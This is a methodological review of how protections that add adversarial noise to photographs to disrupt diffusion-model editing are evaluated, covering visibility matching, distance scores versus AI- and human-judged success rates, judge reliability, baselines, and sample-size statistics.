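Kim and colleagues report that this improves image quality and makes the noise harder to remove. The table compares BlurGuard with the best rival on each score, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. On Helen, a collection of portraits, the perturbation covers only the face.

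| Photographs | LPIPS ↓, BlurGuard / best rival | SSIM ↑, BlurGuard / best rival | PSNR ↑, BlurGuard / best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Edit | 0.21 / 0.30 | 0.93 / 0.74 | 31.1 / 29.3 dB |
| MagicBrush | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.89 / 0.76 | 30.1 / 31.1 dB |
| Helen | 0.11 / 0.06 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 36.5 / 40.4 dB |

BlurGuard does better on all three scores on ImageNet-Edit. On the other two collections it does better only on SSIM, with a tie on Helen. SSIM penalises blurred noise only lightly, so it could rise even if people saw no improvement.

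BlurGuard's better image quality on ImageNet-Edit came with weaker disruption. When nobody tried to remove the noise, edits of BlurGuard-protected images had an FID of 116.2, compared with 189.0 to 255.6 for its four rivals (higher is better for the protector). BlurGuard disrupted edits more than its rivals only after attempts to remove the noise. Someone who expects an adversary to edit the file as posted might reasonably prefer one of the methods with more visible noise.

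### Comparing methods at equal visibility

An experimenter can test each method at several budgets and plot disruption against visibility. Suppose that at 8/255 method A has an LPIPS of 0.10 between photographs and 0.45 between edits, while method B has 0.16 and 0.50. B disrupts the edits more, but its perturbation is also more visible. If B scores 0.06 and 0.30 at 4/255, a straight line between its two points gives about 0.38 between edits at an input LPIPS of 0.10, which is 0.07 below A. Random noise, the control, also needs its own curve so that each method is compared with equally visible noise.

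Published budget sweeps are often too narrow to compare methods on both visible damage and disruption. Kim and colleagues varied the budget from 1/255 to 16/255 for several methods, but they plotted input LPIPS against the protection lost when someone tries to remove the noise. A method that gives little protection can do well on such a plot because it has little to lose. Gu and colleagues' sweep covers only SPIN. They found little extra disruption above 8/255 and more visible distortion, which supports their choice of budget. However, they used 20 steps of 1/255 at every budget. A pixel value needs at least 16 of those steps to reach a limit of 16/255, so some of the levelling off may come from too few steps.

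The choice of visibility measure can change which method ranks best. Kim and colleagues also tested BlurGuard at two budgets without its penalty on the frequency bands. The disruption scores below were measured after attempts to remove the noise.

| Version | Input PSNR ↑ | Input SSIM ↑ | LPIPS between edits ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 16/255 | 31.1 dB | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Without the penalty, 16/255 | 31.1 dB | 0.69 | 0.40 |
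| Without the penalty, 4/255 | 32.0 dB | 0.91 | 0.19 |

At equal PSNR, the version without the penalty disrupts the edits more, but at nearly equal SSIM, the full method disrupts them far more. LPIPS is a better default than PSNR or SSIM for matching visible damage, since Laidlaw and colleagues found that it tracks human judgments well, but the experimenter should check that the ranking stays the same under other measures.

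Matching works best when done separately for each photograph, because visibility varied so much within *RAID*. The experimenter can try a budget, measure LPIPS, and adjust the budget until the score reaches an agreed value, such as 0.10. An attack can also include such a limit from the start. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) replaced the pixel budget with a limit on SSIM. On small images of digits and objects, its attacks defeated classifiers trained to resist attacks, and the altered images looked better than those of existing methods. But the score used for matching should be one that none of the compared methods optimised, since an optimiser can exploit whatever a score overlooks.

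Using human judgments avoids this problem. Laidlaw and colleagues set small, medium and large limits for each attack so that people detected the attacks at each level about equally often, then compared success rates within each level. Of the five conventional attacks, those that limit the 2-norm were the strongest for their visibility, and the two that limit LPIPS were stronger still. The researchers tested each attack on a classifier trained to resist it, so differences in the classifiers' strength may have affected the ranking.

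The same procedure would work for protected photographs, but the result depends on how people view them. People who see a photograph for one second may miss noise that a careful viewer would find, while Sen and colleagues' participants could watch the noise grow and switch back to the original. Visitors to a website see only the protected photograph, but its owner can compare it with the original before deciding to post it. A useful study would test both situations. In one task, people would judge whether two photographs are the same or different, with identical pairs mixed in. In a separate task, they would see a single photograph and report whether anything looks wrong with it.

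## Does a large difference between edits mean the unwanted edit failed?

A large difference between paired edits proves that the perturbation changed the editor's output, but the adversary may still have succeeded, because a different picture can satisfy the same prompt. On average, protections that change the edit more also spoil more edits, with some striking exceptions. Some researchers therefore ask a person or an AI model to judge whether each edit worked. These judgments are sometimes wrong too, and the main score based on them also counts edits that would have failed anyway as successes for the protection.

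### One valid edit among many

An edit can differ greatly from the edit of the clean photograph and still give the adversary what they wanted. In the FaceLock example, a failed defence scored well largely because it produced a hat of a different colour. Dong and colleagues make this a general objection to PSNR and LPIPS. In their main example, the prompt is "make her a witch". The editor gave the woman heavy witch make-up when the photograph was clean, and features such as a pointed hat when PhotoGuard's diffusion attack or Semantic Attack had perturbed it. PSNR against the clean edit was 14.50 decibels for PhotoGuard and 21.32 for Semantic Attack, which means the squared error was nearly five times as large for PhotoGuard. She is recognisably a witch in both pictures, so neither attack stopped the edit.

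The same paper's results for an editor called HQ-Edit are stronger evidence than a single example. Dong and colleagues tested it with eight protections and two sets of prompts. PSNR between the paired edits was lower with the second set for all eight protections, which would normally mean better protection, but the share of edits that AI judges considered defeated fell by 22 to 43 percentage points. For EditShield, PSNR fell from 9.90 to 9.08 decibels while that share fell from 88 to 45 percent. HQ-Edit probably redraws so much of a photograph that two of its edits can differ greatly whether or not the protection has worked.

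*Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits*, by four of the same researchers, nevertheless measures protection only by the distances between edits. In one example, the prompt is "make the grass purple" and the protected photograph turns entirely purple. The paper presents this as a catastrophic failure of the editor, but the grass is purple as requested, and whether the picture is useless depends on what the adversary wanted it for.

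### Judging the edit itself

Dong and colleagues instead count an edit as defeated if it misses the prompt or has serious damage that the prompt didn't call for. The immunization success rate (ISR) is the share of perturbed edits that meet this definition.

Two multimodal AI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge every edit independently. If v_i and w_i are their verdicts on edit i, with 1 for a defeated edit and 0 otherwise, then over N edits

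ISR = (1/N) · Σ v_i · w_i

Both judges must agree that the edit was defeated, so any disagreement counts against the protection.

On 100 images, SIFM had the highest ISR with all three editors. It scored 79 percent on Stable Diffusion 3, 83 percent on InstructPix2Pix and 97 percent on HQ-Edit, while the best rivals scored 70, 75 and 92 percent. SIFM pushes the editor's internal features away from those of the clean edit to try to make the new edit miss the prompt, and shrinks them to try to degrade the picture. ISR counts both kinds of failure, so it favours SIFM's design, just as LPIPS favours methods that maximise distance.

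SIFM's tuning experiment suggests that ISR is noisy at this sample size. Dong and colleagues varied the balance between the two aims by a factor of a million. PSNR between the edits stayed between 15.76 and 15.85 decibels, but ISR ranged from 70 to 79 percent. With 100 images the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so chance could explain much of that range. They kept the setting that scored 79 percent, which may have slightly inflated the main result.

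### Do distance and ISR rank methods alike?

Gu and colleagues provide the largest comparison of the two kinds of score. They tested ten protections on two editors, using 500 images from the Pico-Banana collection that included portraits of public figures, news pictures, landscapes and artworks. They used Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL as judges, again requiring both to agree.

SPIN, their own method, runs the start of an edit and then splits it into four versions with different added noise. For each version, it predicts the finished latent in a single step instead of running the remaining denoising steps. It then adjusts the perturbation to push the four predictions, on average, away from the latent of the clean edit. Because SPIN optimises a distance, ISR is a more independent test of it than LPIPS, which also measures distance.

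| Method | Stable Diffusion 3: LPIPS | ISR | InstructPix2Pix: LPIPS | ISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.673 | 90% | 0.697 | 94% |
| AdvDM | 0.539 | 84% | 0.439 | 85% |
| Mist | 0.525 | 56% | 0.506 | 86% |
| SIFM | 0.499 | 82% | 0.513 | 91% |
| Semantic Attack | 0.454 | 68% | 0.497 | 86% |
| DCT-Shield | 0.421 | 70% | 0.424 | 77% |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 0.395 | 66% | 0.509 | 83% |
| SDS | 0.380 | 64% | 0.470 | 86% |
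| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 0.325 | 58% | 0.559 | 83% |
| EditShield | 0.318 | 60% | 0.420 | 77% |

SPIN leads on both scores. On Stable Diffusion 3, Mist has the third-highest LPIPS but the lowest ISR. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree overall. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

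For Stable Diffusion 3, Σd² is 60, so ρ is 1 − 360/990, or about 0.64. Mist alone contributes 49 of the 60, and the correlation over the other nine methods is about 0.97.

The higher figure shows how much the correlation depends on one method, but it isn't a better estimate, because leaving out the exception after seeing the results would make almost any two rankings agree. Even with all ten methods, an approximate 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about 0 to 0.9. On InstructPix2Pix the correlation is 0.62, and leaving out Mist only raises it to 0.66. PhotoGuard's encoder attack has the second-highest LPIPS on that model but ties for third-lowest ISR. In Dong and colleagues' results, the correlation is 1 for five methods on Stable Diffusion 3, 0.61 for eight on HQ-Edit and 0.42 for eight on InstructPix2Pix.

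Mist's low ISR may be a real example of a changed picture that still follows the prompt. Gu and colleagues observe that many of the older methods mainly add texture or shift the colours slightly, leaving the requested edit largely intact. But the number is suspicious. On new instructions, Mist's ISR rose to 66 percent and AdvDM's fell to 68, which shrank the gap between them from 28 points to 2, although LPIPS hardly changed for either method. All ten ISR values in the Stable Diffusion 3 column are also even numbers. The odds against that are about a thousand to one with 500 images, but a score out of 50 is always an even percentage. The judges may therefore have scored a subset of only 50 images, which would give Mist's ISR a standard error of about 7 points.

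Dong and colleagues cite a much smaller discrepancy as evidence that ISR is necessary. On InstructPix2Pix, Mist had a higher LPIPS than a method called ACE (0.442 against 0.426) but a lower ISR (64 against 68 percent). With 100 images, the ISR gap is four edits, which could easily be chance.

All these correlations are between averages over many images, so LPIPS could rank the methods well and still predict poorly which individual edits failed. An experimenter can check this by comparing the LPIPS distance with the verdict for each pair of edits, ideally within a single method.

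### How reliable are the judges?

Dong and colleagues asked three people to judge 150 of the edits. Two people agreed 76 percent of the time on whether the protection had succeeded, and a person and an AI model agreed almost as often, 74 percent of the time. But these percentages include agreement by chance. If two judges each picked 70 percent of the edits at random and said the protection had succeeded on those, they would agree on about 58 percent of all the edits.

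Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the judges did call 70 percent of edits defeated, 74 percent agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.38.

The two Gemini models also agreed with each other 74 percent of the time. Because ISR counts each disagreement as a failed protection, it is 13 points below the average of the models' separate success rates in this sample, which is why Dong and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound. The rule removes mistakes that only one judge makes but not those that both make, and two models from the same family may share many of them. Gu and colleagues use judges from different developers, which should help, but they don't report comparing those judges with people.

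Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger human study in *VETO*. VETO protects a photograph by blurring the editor's attention across it, so that the editor can't pick out the details it needs. They tested VETO and three rivals on two recent editors, FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, and also edited the unprotected photographs. Ten participants judged 9,000 edits, one person per edit, without knowing which editor or protection had been used. An edit succeeded only if it followed the instruction, made no important unrequested changes, kept the right person or object and had no major visual defects. Gemini 3.5 Flash applied the same criteria.

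The table gives the percentage of successful edits on EditBench, one of Grebe and colleagues' three sets of tasks. EditBench asks for changes of background, style and weather. A lower percentage is better for the protector. Each method uses the budget they selected for it, so the table doesn't rank the methods at equal visibility.

| Photograph | FLUX.2: Gemini | People | FIBO-Edit: Gemini | People |
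|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 70.0 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 79.7 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 20.0 | 18.3 | 50.0 | 73.3 |
| EditShield | 14.0 | 20.3 | 33.7 | 46.7 |
| DeContext | 25.7 | 35.0 | 18.7 | 34.3 |
| VETO | 2.3 | 1.3 | 17.7 | 19.0 |

VETO works best here by both Gemini's and the participants' ratings, but the two sets of ratings differ considerably for the other methods. PhotoGuard lowered the success rate on FIBO-Edit by 20.7 points in Gemini's ratings but only 6.3 in people's. Gemini rated FIBO-Edit's output more strictly than people did for every method, and a judge that is too strict makes a protection look more effective than it is. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a test of how reliably editors follow instructions, found a similar bias in Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with the majority of five human raters in roughly 80 percent of cases and often rejected edits over subtle changes that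 people accepted.

Grebe and colleagues also had five people rate the same 300 edits. Gemini agreed with the majority on 87 percent of them (kappa 0.60). Qwen3-VL, a version of which Gu and colleagues used as a judge, agreed on 72 percent (kappa 0.37). Almost anyone can recognise a ruined picture, but people differ over whether an ordinary edit is good enough, so agreement was lower for the unprotected photographs that provide the baseline. Two people agreed on 97 percent of FLUX.2 edits of VETO-protected photographs but on only 75 percent of edits of unprotected ones.

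Lee and colleagues had participants rank five versions of each edit by how well the protection had disrupted the requested change. Such a ranking can show which method people consider strongest, but the top-ranked version could still show the requested change.

### The wording of the question

How a researcher combines questions can change the verdicts considerably. When Grebe and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL about the four criteria separately and counted any fault as a failure, its agreement with people fell from 72 to 57 percent and kappa fell to 0.22. Gemini's agreement hardly changed. Each extra question gives the judge another chance to reject a good edit. A judge that wrongly finds a fault 10 percent of the time on each of four independent questions will reject 34 percent of good edits.

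ISR uses two questions, so the same error rate would reject 19 percent of good edits. Requiring a second judge to agree before rejecting an edit would cut this to about 4 percent if the two judges made independent mistakes, but it wouldn't help if they made the same mistakes.

Gu and colleagues' instructions may also bias the judges towards answering that the edit failed, because they describe the second picture as the result of editing "a protected/immunized version of the original image". Grebe and colleagues' instructions don't mention protection. An experimenter can test for this bias by giving the judges the same pictures with and without the phrase, or by including clean edits with the same description.

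What counts as protection also depends on the questions used to judge the edit. Gu and colleagues ask whether the edit follows the instruction and whether it is badly damaged, but not whether it still shows the same person. If an undamaged edit follows the instruction but shows a stranger, they count it as a success for the adversary, while Grebe and colleagues' criteria make it a success for the protection.

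### Edits that fail without protection

Editors often fail on clean photographs. Across the tasks and two editors that Grebe and colleagues tested, people rejected between 11 and 41 percent of clean edits, and Gemini rejected between 17 and 51 percent. A score that counts only failed perturbed edits would attribute to the protection failures that would have happened without it.

EditShield's result on FIBO-Edit shows that a failure rate can be misleading without the rate for unprotected images. When the task was to put the photograph's subject in a new scene, Gemini classified 53 percent of edits as failures with EditShield at a budget of 12/255. Without any protection, 51 percent failed, a difference of three edits out of 150.

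Neither Dong and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues report ISR for clean edits, but their results suggest that it could be high. In Dong and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 3, EditShield had an ISR of 50 percent, even though its edits were closer to the clean ones (a PSNR of 22.88 decibels) than those random noise produced in Gu and colleagues' experiment. With a second set of prompts, EditShield's ISR was only 26 percent. In Gu and colleagues' test, the ISR of PhotoGuard's encoder attack rose from 58 to 67 percent on new instructions, even though LPIPS fell slightly. This attack doesn't use the prompt, so the simplest explanation is that the new instructions were harder for the editor to follow.

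Let F be the failure rate of clean edits and F' that of perturbed ones. If the protection never rescues an edit that would otherwise have failed, the share of workable edits that it prevents is

(F' − F) / (1 − F)

For an ISR of 58 percent, this gives 48 percent if a fifth of clean edits fail, but only 16 percent if half of them do. For SPIN's 90 percent, it gives 88 and 80 percent in the same two cases. The missing baseline therefore matters little for SPIN, but accounting for it could remove most of the apparent effect of the weaker methods.

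Paired seeds make it possible to count how many edits the protection spoiled and how many it rescued. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, 70 clean edits work and 45 perturbed edits work. The protection may have spoiled 35 edits and rescued 10, or spoiled 25 and rescued none, and ISR is 55 percent either way. Reporting both counts shows whether the perturbation sometimes helps the adversary. Scoring edits of photographs with added random noise in the same way shows how many verdicts change merely because the input did.

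Tang and Bharati (2026) apply the same principle to a similarity score in *PREEMPT*. They make the same edits to protected and unprotected photographs and subtract one score from the other. On InstructPix2Pix, edited photographs that Mist had protected had an average similarity to the original of 0.469, which is 0.531 below a perfect score. Unprotected photographs averaged 0.729 after editing, so the requested edit accounts for about half of that drop. AdvDM's score was 0.270, which leaves a difference of 0.459 after the subtraction, compared with 0.260 for Mist.

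Other comparisons omit the baseline of edits made from clean photographs. Zhao and colleagues measure how well the edit follows the instruction, on 100 images and 200 tasks. They report that their protection lowered this score by 81 percent on Step1X-Edit and 72 percent on Qwen-Image-Edit, relative to the strongest rival protection. These percentages don't measure how far the score fell from that of clean edits. Nasery and colleagues checked whether errors by their AI judge explained the low success rates of older protections on commercial editors. The example outputs they show are high quality, though some don't follow the instruction. These failures count towards a protection's success rate even if the editor would have made the same mistake with the clean photograph.

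### Can protection help the adversary?

The main evidence that protection can make an edit follow the prompt more closely comes from Tang and colleagues, who measured higher prompt scores after PhotoGuard had protected the photographs. Protected photographs matched or beat clean ones more often when the prompt was unrelated to the photograph than when it was close to the caption, but the unrelated prompts are less relevant to protection. For example, a photograph of a young girl going into a wooden cabin was paired with an unrelated prompt describing two cats on a couch, and an adversary who wants a picture of two cats doesn't need a photograph of the girl.

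The effect was most frequent when the prompt asked for an artistic style. With Cubism, the protected photograph's edit fitted the prompt at least as well as the clean one's in 93 percent of cases by CLIPScore and 85 percent by PAC-S++, the highest shares among the seven styles in the paper's *Supplemental Material*. A perturbation that breaks up smooth surfaces might make the scoring model rate a picture as more Cubist, which could partly explain these high shares. Post-Impressionism had the lowest share by CLIPScore, at 66 percent. When Mist or Glaze protected paintings, the shares were 54 to 57 percent, close to what random changes in the score would produce.

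Tang and colleagues also replaced PhotoGuard's perturbation with Gaussian noise that had a standard deviation of 5 levels out of 255. Average prompt scores again rose for both kinds of prompt and on both metrics, so the rise doesn't depend on the adversarial pattern. This supports their explanation that the editor fills noisy areas with content from the prompt.

The finding is limited to automatic scores and one older editor, Stable Diffusion v1.5. A higher prompt score doesn't establish that the adversary got a better fake, since the edit could follow the prompt more closely but look less like the person in the photograph. In Grebe and colleagues' study of newer editors, where people also checked identity and quality, every protection lowered the success rate on every set of tasks. Both results can be true, because a perturbation can weaken the photograph's influence on the edit while strengthening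 the prompt's.

### What distances are still good for

Distances between edits are still useful because a computer can calculate PSNR or LPIPS for thousands of pairs without a paid service, and another laboratory with the same pictures and code can reproduce the numbers. Having people or a model judge the edits is slower and less stable. Grebe and colleagues needed ten participants for their 9,000 ratings, and Qwen3-VL gave unusable answers for 15 of 300 edits. A company may also change or withdraw the model that produced a published score.

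Distances also reflect changes too small to affect whether an edit counts as failed. When Gu and colleagues increased the number of versions that SPIN considers from one to four, LPIPS on InstructPix2Pix rose from 0.685 to 0.697. A yes-or-no score would probably miss an improvement that small, especially when more than nine in ten edits already fail. Researchers can use such differences to tune a method, provided they later check that the final version stops more edits.

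A continuous score can also rate the edit itself instead of measuring its distance from the clean edit. Grebe and colleagues also used EditReward, a model that rates how well an edit follows the instruction and how good it looks. On EditBench with FIBO-Edit, Gemini's success rates for DeContext and VETO were nearly equal, at 18.7 and 17.7 percent. But DeContext's edits scored 0.832 on EditReward and VETO's scored 0.215, where a lower score means a poorer edit. People also accepted more of DeContext's edits, 34.3 percent compared with 19.0 percent of VETO's.

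If two edits made with the same seed have a distance of zero, the protection had no effect on that edit, even if the edit failed. An ISR verdict alone can't show whether the protection had an effect. Experimenters can therefore compute the distance for every pair first, set aside identical or nearly identical pairs as unaffected, and have people judge both edits in a random sample of the rest. The unaffected pairs still belong in the total used to calculate the success rate.

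## How many images, seeds, prompts and editors does a fair test need?

The number of different photographs usually limits a test's precision more than the number of edits. Extra seeds and prompts show how the test photographs respond to varied conditions, but provide little information about other photographs. Telling apart two protections that differ by half a decibel can easily take more than a hundred photographs. The test also needs prompts, seeds and editors that the protector didn't use for tuning, because the adversary chooses all three.

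### Seeds are repeated measurements

Suppose an experimenter edits N photographs with K seeds each and computes the PSNR between every clean edit and its perturbed counterpart. The scores vary because some photographs are easier to disrupt than others, and because the score for any one photograph changes with the seed. If σ_b² is the variance between photographs and σ_s² the variance between seeds within a photograph, the variance of the overall mean is

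Var(mean) = σ_b²/N + σ_s²/(N · K)

Its square root is the standard error. Extra seeds shrink only the second term. In the table, both variances are 4, so each source has a standard deviation of 2 decibels.

| Photographs | Seeds per photograph | Pairs of edits | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 0.37 dB |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 0.26 dB |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 0.18 dB |

Using twenty times as many seeds reduces the standard error by less than a third, while using four times as many photographs halves it. With 60 photographs, the standard error would be 0.26 decibels even with unlimited seeds.

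Treating the 1,200 pairs in the second row as independent cases would give a standard error of 0.08 decibels, a third of the correct value. An experimenter can avoid this mistake by first averaging the scores for each photograph. The standard deviation of those N averages, divided by √N, is a standard error that includes both kinds of variation.

A second seed per photograph is still worthwhile because it allows an estimate of σ_s². Beyond that, the best number depends on computing time. If perturbing a photograph takes time P and making a pair of edits takes time Q, the most precise design for a fixed total time has about

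K = √((P/Q) · (σ_s²/σ_b²))

If results vary as much between seeds as between photographs, and each pair of edits takes ten seconds, five or six seeds per photograph are optimal for PhotoGuard's diffusion attack, which takes 311 seconds per photograph. SPIN takes only 16 seconds per photograph, so one seed is nearly optimal.

These formulas assume that each photograph has its own seeds. If one seed serves the whole collection, its noise may make every edit a little easier or harder to disrupt, and adding photographs won't average this out. Kang and colleagues' test used a single seed and so has this problem. Using a different seed for each photograph, and the same seed for that photograph's clean and perturbed edits, solves it without requiring more edits.

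### Comparing two attacks

When two attacks have perturbed the same photographs, the experimenter should compare the attacks photograph by photograph. Let d be the difference between their average scores on one photograph. A photograph that resists one attack will often resist the other too, and this correlation lowers the variance of d, just as matching seeds does.

In PhotoGuard's test of 60 edits, the encoder and diffusion attacks differed in mean PSNR by 1.33 decibels, with standard deviations of 2.78 and 2.23. If each edit came from a different photograph and the scores were uncorrelated, the difference would have a standard error of 0.46 decibels and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2.2. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard error would be 0.30 and the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.9. Researchers can't calculate the correlation from a table of means and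 standard deviations, so they need the scores for each photograph to find the narrower interval.

The variance of d also determines how many photographs a comparison needs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual five-percent threshold,

N ≈ 7.85 · Var(d)/Δ²

If d has a standard deviation of 2 decibels, detecting a difference of 1 decibel takes about 32 photographs, and detecting half a decibel takes about 126. Yes-or-no verdicts require far more photographs. If the verdicts on two attacks disagree for a fifth of the photographs, detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in success rate takes about 620.

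Resampling gives a confidence interval without assuming that the differences follow a bell curve. A program draws N photographs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and takes all the edits of each one. It then averages the difference between the attacks and repeats this several thousand times. The confidence interval spans the middle 95 percent of these averages. The program must draw photographs rather than individual edits, because drawing edits would wrongly count seeds as independent cases.

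### What published tests can detect

The table applies the standard error formula to six published designs, again with an assumed variance of 4 between pictures and, for simplicity, another 4 for everything that varies within a picture. The last column therefore compares the designs but doesn't estimate their actual errors.

| Test | Pictures | Conditions per picture | Pairs of edits | Standard error |
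|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | up to 60 | 1 | 60 | 0.37 dB |
| DiffusionGuard | 42 | 5 masks × 10 prompts | 2,100 | 0.31 dB |
| Kang and colleagues | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.28 dB |
| Semantic Attack | 150 | 2 prompts × 20 seeds | 6,000 | 0.17 dB |
| SPIN | 500 | 6 prompts | 3,000 | 0.10 dB |
| Lee and colleagues | 500 | 2 prompts × 10 seeds | 10,000 | 0.09 dB |

DiffusionGuard protects images against inpainting, in which the editor keeps an area selected by a mask and redraws the rest. *DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 2,100 edits, but these came from only 42 pictures, 32 of them celebrity portraits. Treating the edits as independent would give a standard error of 0.06 decibels, a fifth of the value in the table.

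Pictures can also be grouped by subject. Semantic Attack's original test used 150 generated pictures, 50 each of dogs, horses and men. Twenty seeds were more than enough, but three subjects are weak evidence about how the attack would work on a bus or a landscape. Lee and colleagues extended this design to ten subjects. If the average score varied between subjects with a standard deviation of 1 decibel, the mean over ten subjects would have a standard error of about 0.3 decibels, however many pictures of each the test included. To draw conclusions about new subjects, the experimenter should resample whole subjects instead of single pictures.

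Readers can't turn an error bar into a confidence interval unless they know what it measures. Lee and colleagues report that PhotoGuard's encoder attack scores 14.75 ± 0.715 decibels on the 500 generated pictures and 14.71 ± 0.101 on ImageNet-Edit, a collection of 80, but they don't define the ± values. A standard error would normally be larger for the smaller collection, and a standard deviation between pictures would rarely be as small as 0.1 decibels. The values may measure the spread between seeds, but that wouldn't explain why the one for ImageNet-Edit is about a seventh the size of the other.

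Some variation comes from training, before anyone edits a picture. Kang and colleagues report that LPIPS had a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.08 across their 100 paintings, so the standard error of the mean is less than 0.01. They trained one version of their model to keep its protection when an attacker fine-tunes it. That version scored 0.622 after the attack, but 0.495 when they repeated the experiment. The gap is more than ten times the standard error, which reflects variation between paintings but not between training runs. Both scores are far above 0.225, their threshold for lost protection, so the main finding holds, but a comparison with a rival method would need several runs of each.

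Results for Lee and colleagues' universal perturbation also vary, depending on the target subject. They trained five versions with different targets, such as a tiger or a sunflower, and PSNR ranged from 14.19 to 14.69 decibels. The tiger version, which they used in the main comparison, had the lowest PSNR but not the highest LPIPS. A difference of a few tenths of a decibel between this method and another could therefore depend on the choice of target.

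### Prompts and masks the attack wasn't tuned on

An attack tuned with one prompt and one noise sample may exploit details that disappear when the adversary uses a different prompt or sample. To test for this, Gu and colleagues computed each perturbation with the photograph's original prompt and evaluated it with new seeds, first on that prompt and then on five new prompts.

On Stable Diffusion 3, SPIN's PSNR between the edits rose from 11.20 decibels on the original prompts to 13.95 on the new ones, so the squared error fell by almost half. ISR fell from 90 to 85 percent, but this drop is less certain because the standard error of a 90 percent rate is 1.3 points with 500 independent verdicts and 4.2 points with 50.

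The new prompts may have required smaller changes, which would account for some of the rise in PSNR that might otherwise be attributed to tuning. PhotoGuard's encoder attack can serve as a check because it doesn't use a prompt. Its PSNR also rose, from 18.96 to 19.80 decibels. Subtracting this 0.84 from SPIN's rise of 2.75 leaves about 1.9 decibels as a rough estimate of the protection that depended on knowing the prompt.

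On InstructPix2Pix, new prompts changed the ranking of PhotoGuard's two attacks.

| Method | PSNR, original prompts | PSNR, new prompts | ISR, original prompts | ISR, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 10.93 dB | 14.13 dB | 94% | 91% |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 13.16 dB | 16.76 dB | 83% | 81% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 13.93 dB | 14.37 dB | 83% | 82% |

The scores on new prompts are the ones that matter to someone posting a photograph. The diffusion attack was 0.8 decibels better than the encoder attack on the original prompts but 2.4 decibels worse on new ones. SPIN's lead over the encoder attack shrank from 3.0 decibels to 0.2 on new prompts, although SPIN kept most of its lead in ISR.

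New prompts stop being a fair test once researchers use them to choose settings. Gu and colleagues compared versions of SPIN that consider one, two, four or eight continuations of an edit. On InstructPix2Pix, going from four to eight lowered PSNR on the original prompts from 10.93 to 10.41 decibels, but raised it on the new prompts from 14.13 to 14.53. They chose four after seeing both sets of results and the extra computing time. With so few options, this probably makes the published score look only slightly better than it should, but a third set of prompts, used once at the end, would have avoided the problem.

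A fair test also needs several masks. Choi and colleagues tuned each perturbation with one mask, then tested it with that mask and four hand-drawn ones. DiffusionGuard's PSNR, where lower means better protection, was 0.27 decibels below PhotoGuard's with the original mask (12.60 against 12.87) and 1.34 decibels below with the new ones (13.19 against 14.53). PhotoGuard lowered the CLIP similarity between edit and prompt by 2.26 points with the original mask, but by only 0.42 with the new ones. DiffusionGuard depends less on the exact outline because Choi and colleagues randomly shrink the mask during tuning. They also leave the prompt empty to avoid tailoring the perturbation to one request.

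### Other editors

Researchers also test for transfer, meaning whether a perturbation tuned on one editor works on others. Lee and colleagues tuned their universal perturbation on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and tested it on three more editors. The table gives the PSNR between clean and perturbed edits, and the CLIP similarity of each edit to its source picture.

| Editor | PSNR between edits | Similarity to source, clean edit | Similarity to source, perturbed edit |
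|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 14.19 dB | 0.744 | 0.673 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 14.23 dB | 0.743 | 0.675 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | 12.17 dB | 0.694 | 0.616 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 15.36 dB | 0.810 | 0.729 |

The perturbation produced a lower PSNR on v2.0 than on the editor it was tuned for, which usually suggests a stronger attack. But a universal version of PhotoGuard's encoder attack also scored lower on v2.0, at 14.33 decibels compared with 16.55 on v1.5, so the newer editor probably turns any change in the input into a larger change in the output. CLIP similarity fell by 0.068 to 0.081 on all four editors, which suggests that the perturbation transferred about equally well to each. A fair comparison therefore ranks attacks within each editor, next to that editor's own random-noise control, instead of ranking raw scores across editors.

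Testing more editors adds little if they are closely related. The results on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v1.5 are almost identical, so using both is hardly stronger evidence than using one. Choi and colleagues tuned on an inpainting model derived from v1.2 and tested transfer on one derived from v2.0. They treat the second as a separate family because its developers trained v2.0 from scratch. Three or four editors are too few for a useful standard error, so a paper should report each editor's results separately instead of relying on their average.

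Small leads in transfer tests need paired analysis too. When Kim and colleagues tested perturbations made with Stable Diffusion v1.4 on v2.1, BlurGuard averaged an LPIPS of 0.41 over 80 pictures and two rivals averaged 0.40. In their main test on these pictures, the standard deviation of LPIPS was about 0.09, which gives each average a standard error of about 0.01. Only the differences between methods on each picture could show whether BlurGuard's lead was real.

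### Processed files

Websites often compress or resize uploaded pictures, and an adversary may process a file further before editing it. If the experimenter tests several kinds of processing and reports an average for each, the results may overstate the protection, because the adversary can choose a different kind for each photograph.

Kim and colleagues therefore use a worst-case score for each image. They apply seven kinds of processing to every protected picture, edit the results, and keep the score that is worst for the protector. If d_im is the LPIPS between the edits of picture i after processing m, the final score is

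worst case = (1/N) · Σ_i min_m d_im

Suppose one picture scores 0.2 after compression and 0.6 after resizing, and another scores 0.6 and 0.2. Each kind of processing averages 0.4 across the two pictures, but each picture's worst-case score is 0.2.

This score gets lower as the list of processing methods gets longer, partly by chance. If seven methods were equally effective and their scores differed only by random variation with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest would average about 0.07 below the mean. All protections and the random-noise control therefore need the same list. The list should also include the unprocessed file, since an adversary may do nothing to it. FID can't be calculated for a single picture, so choosing the worst version of each picture requires another score.

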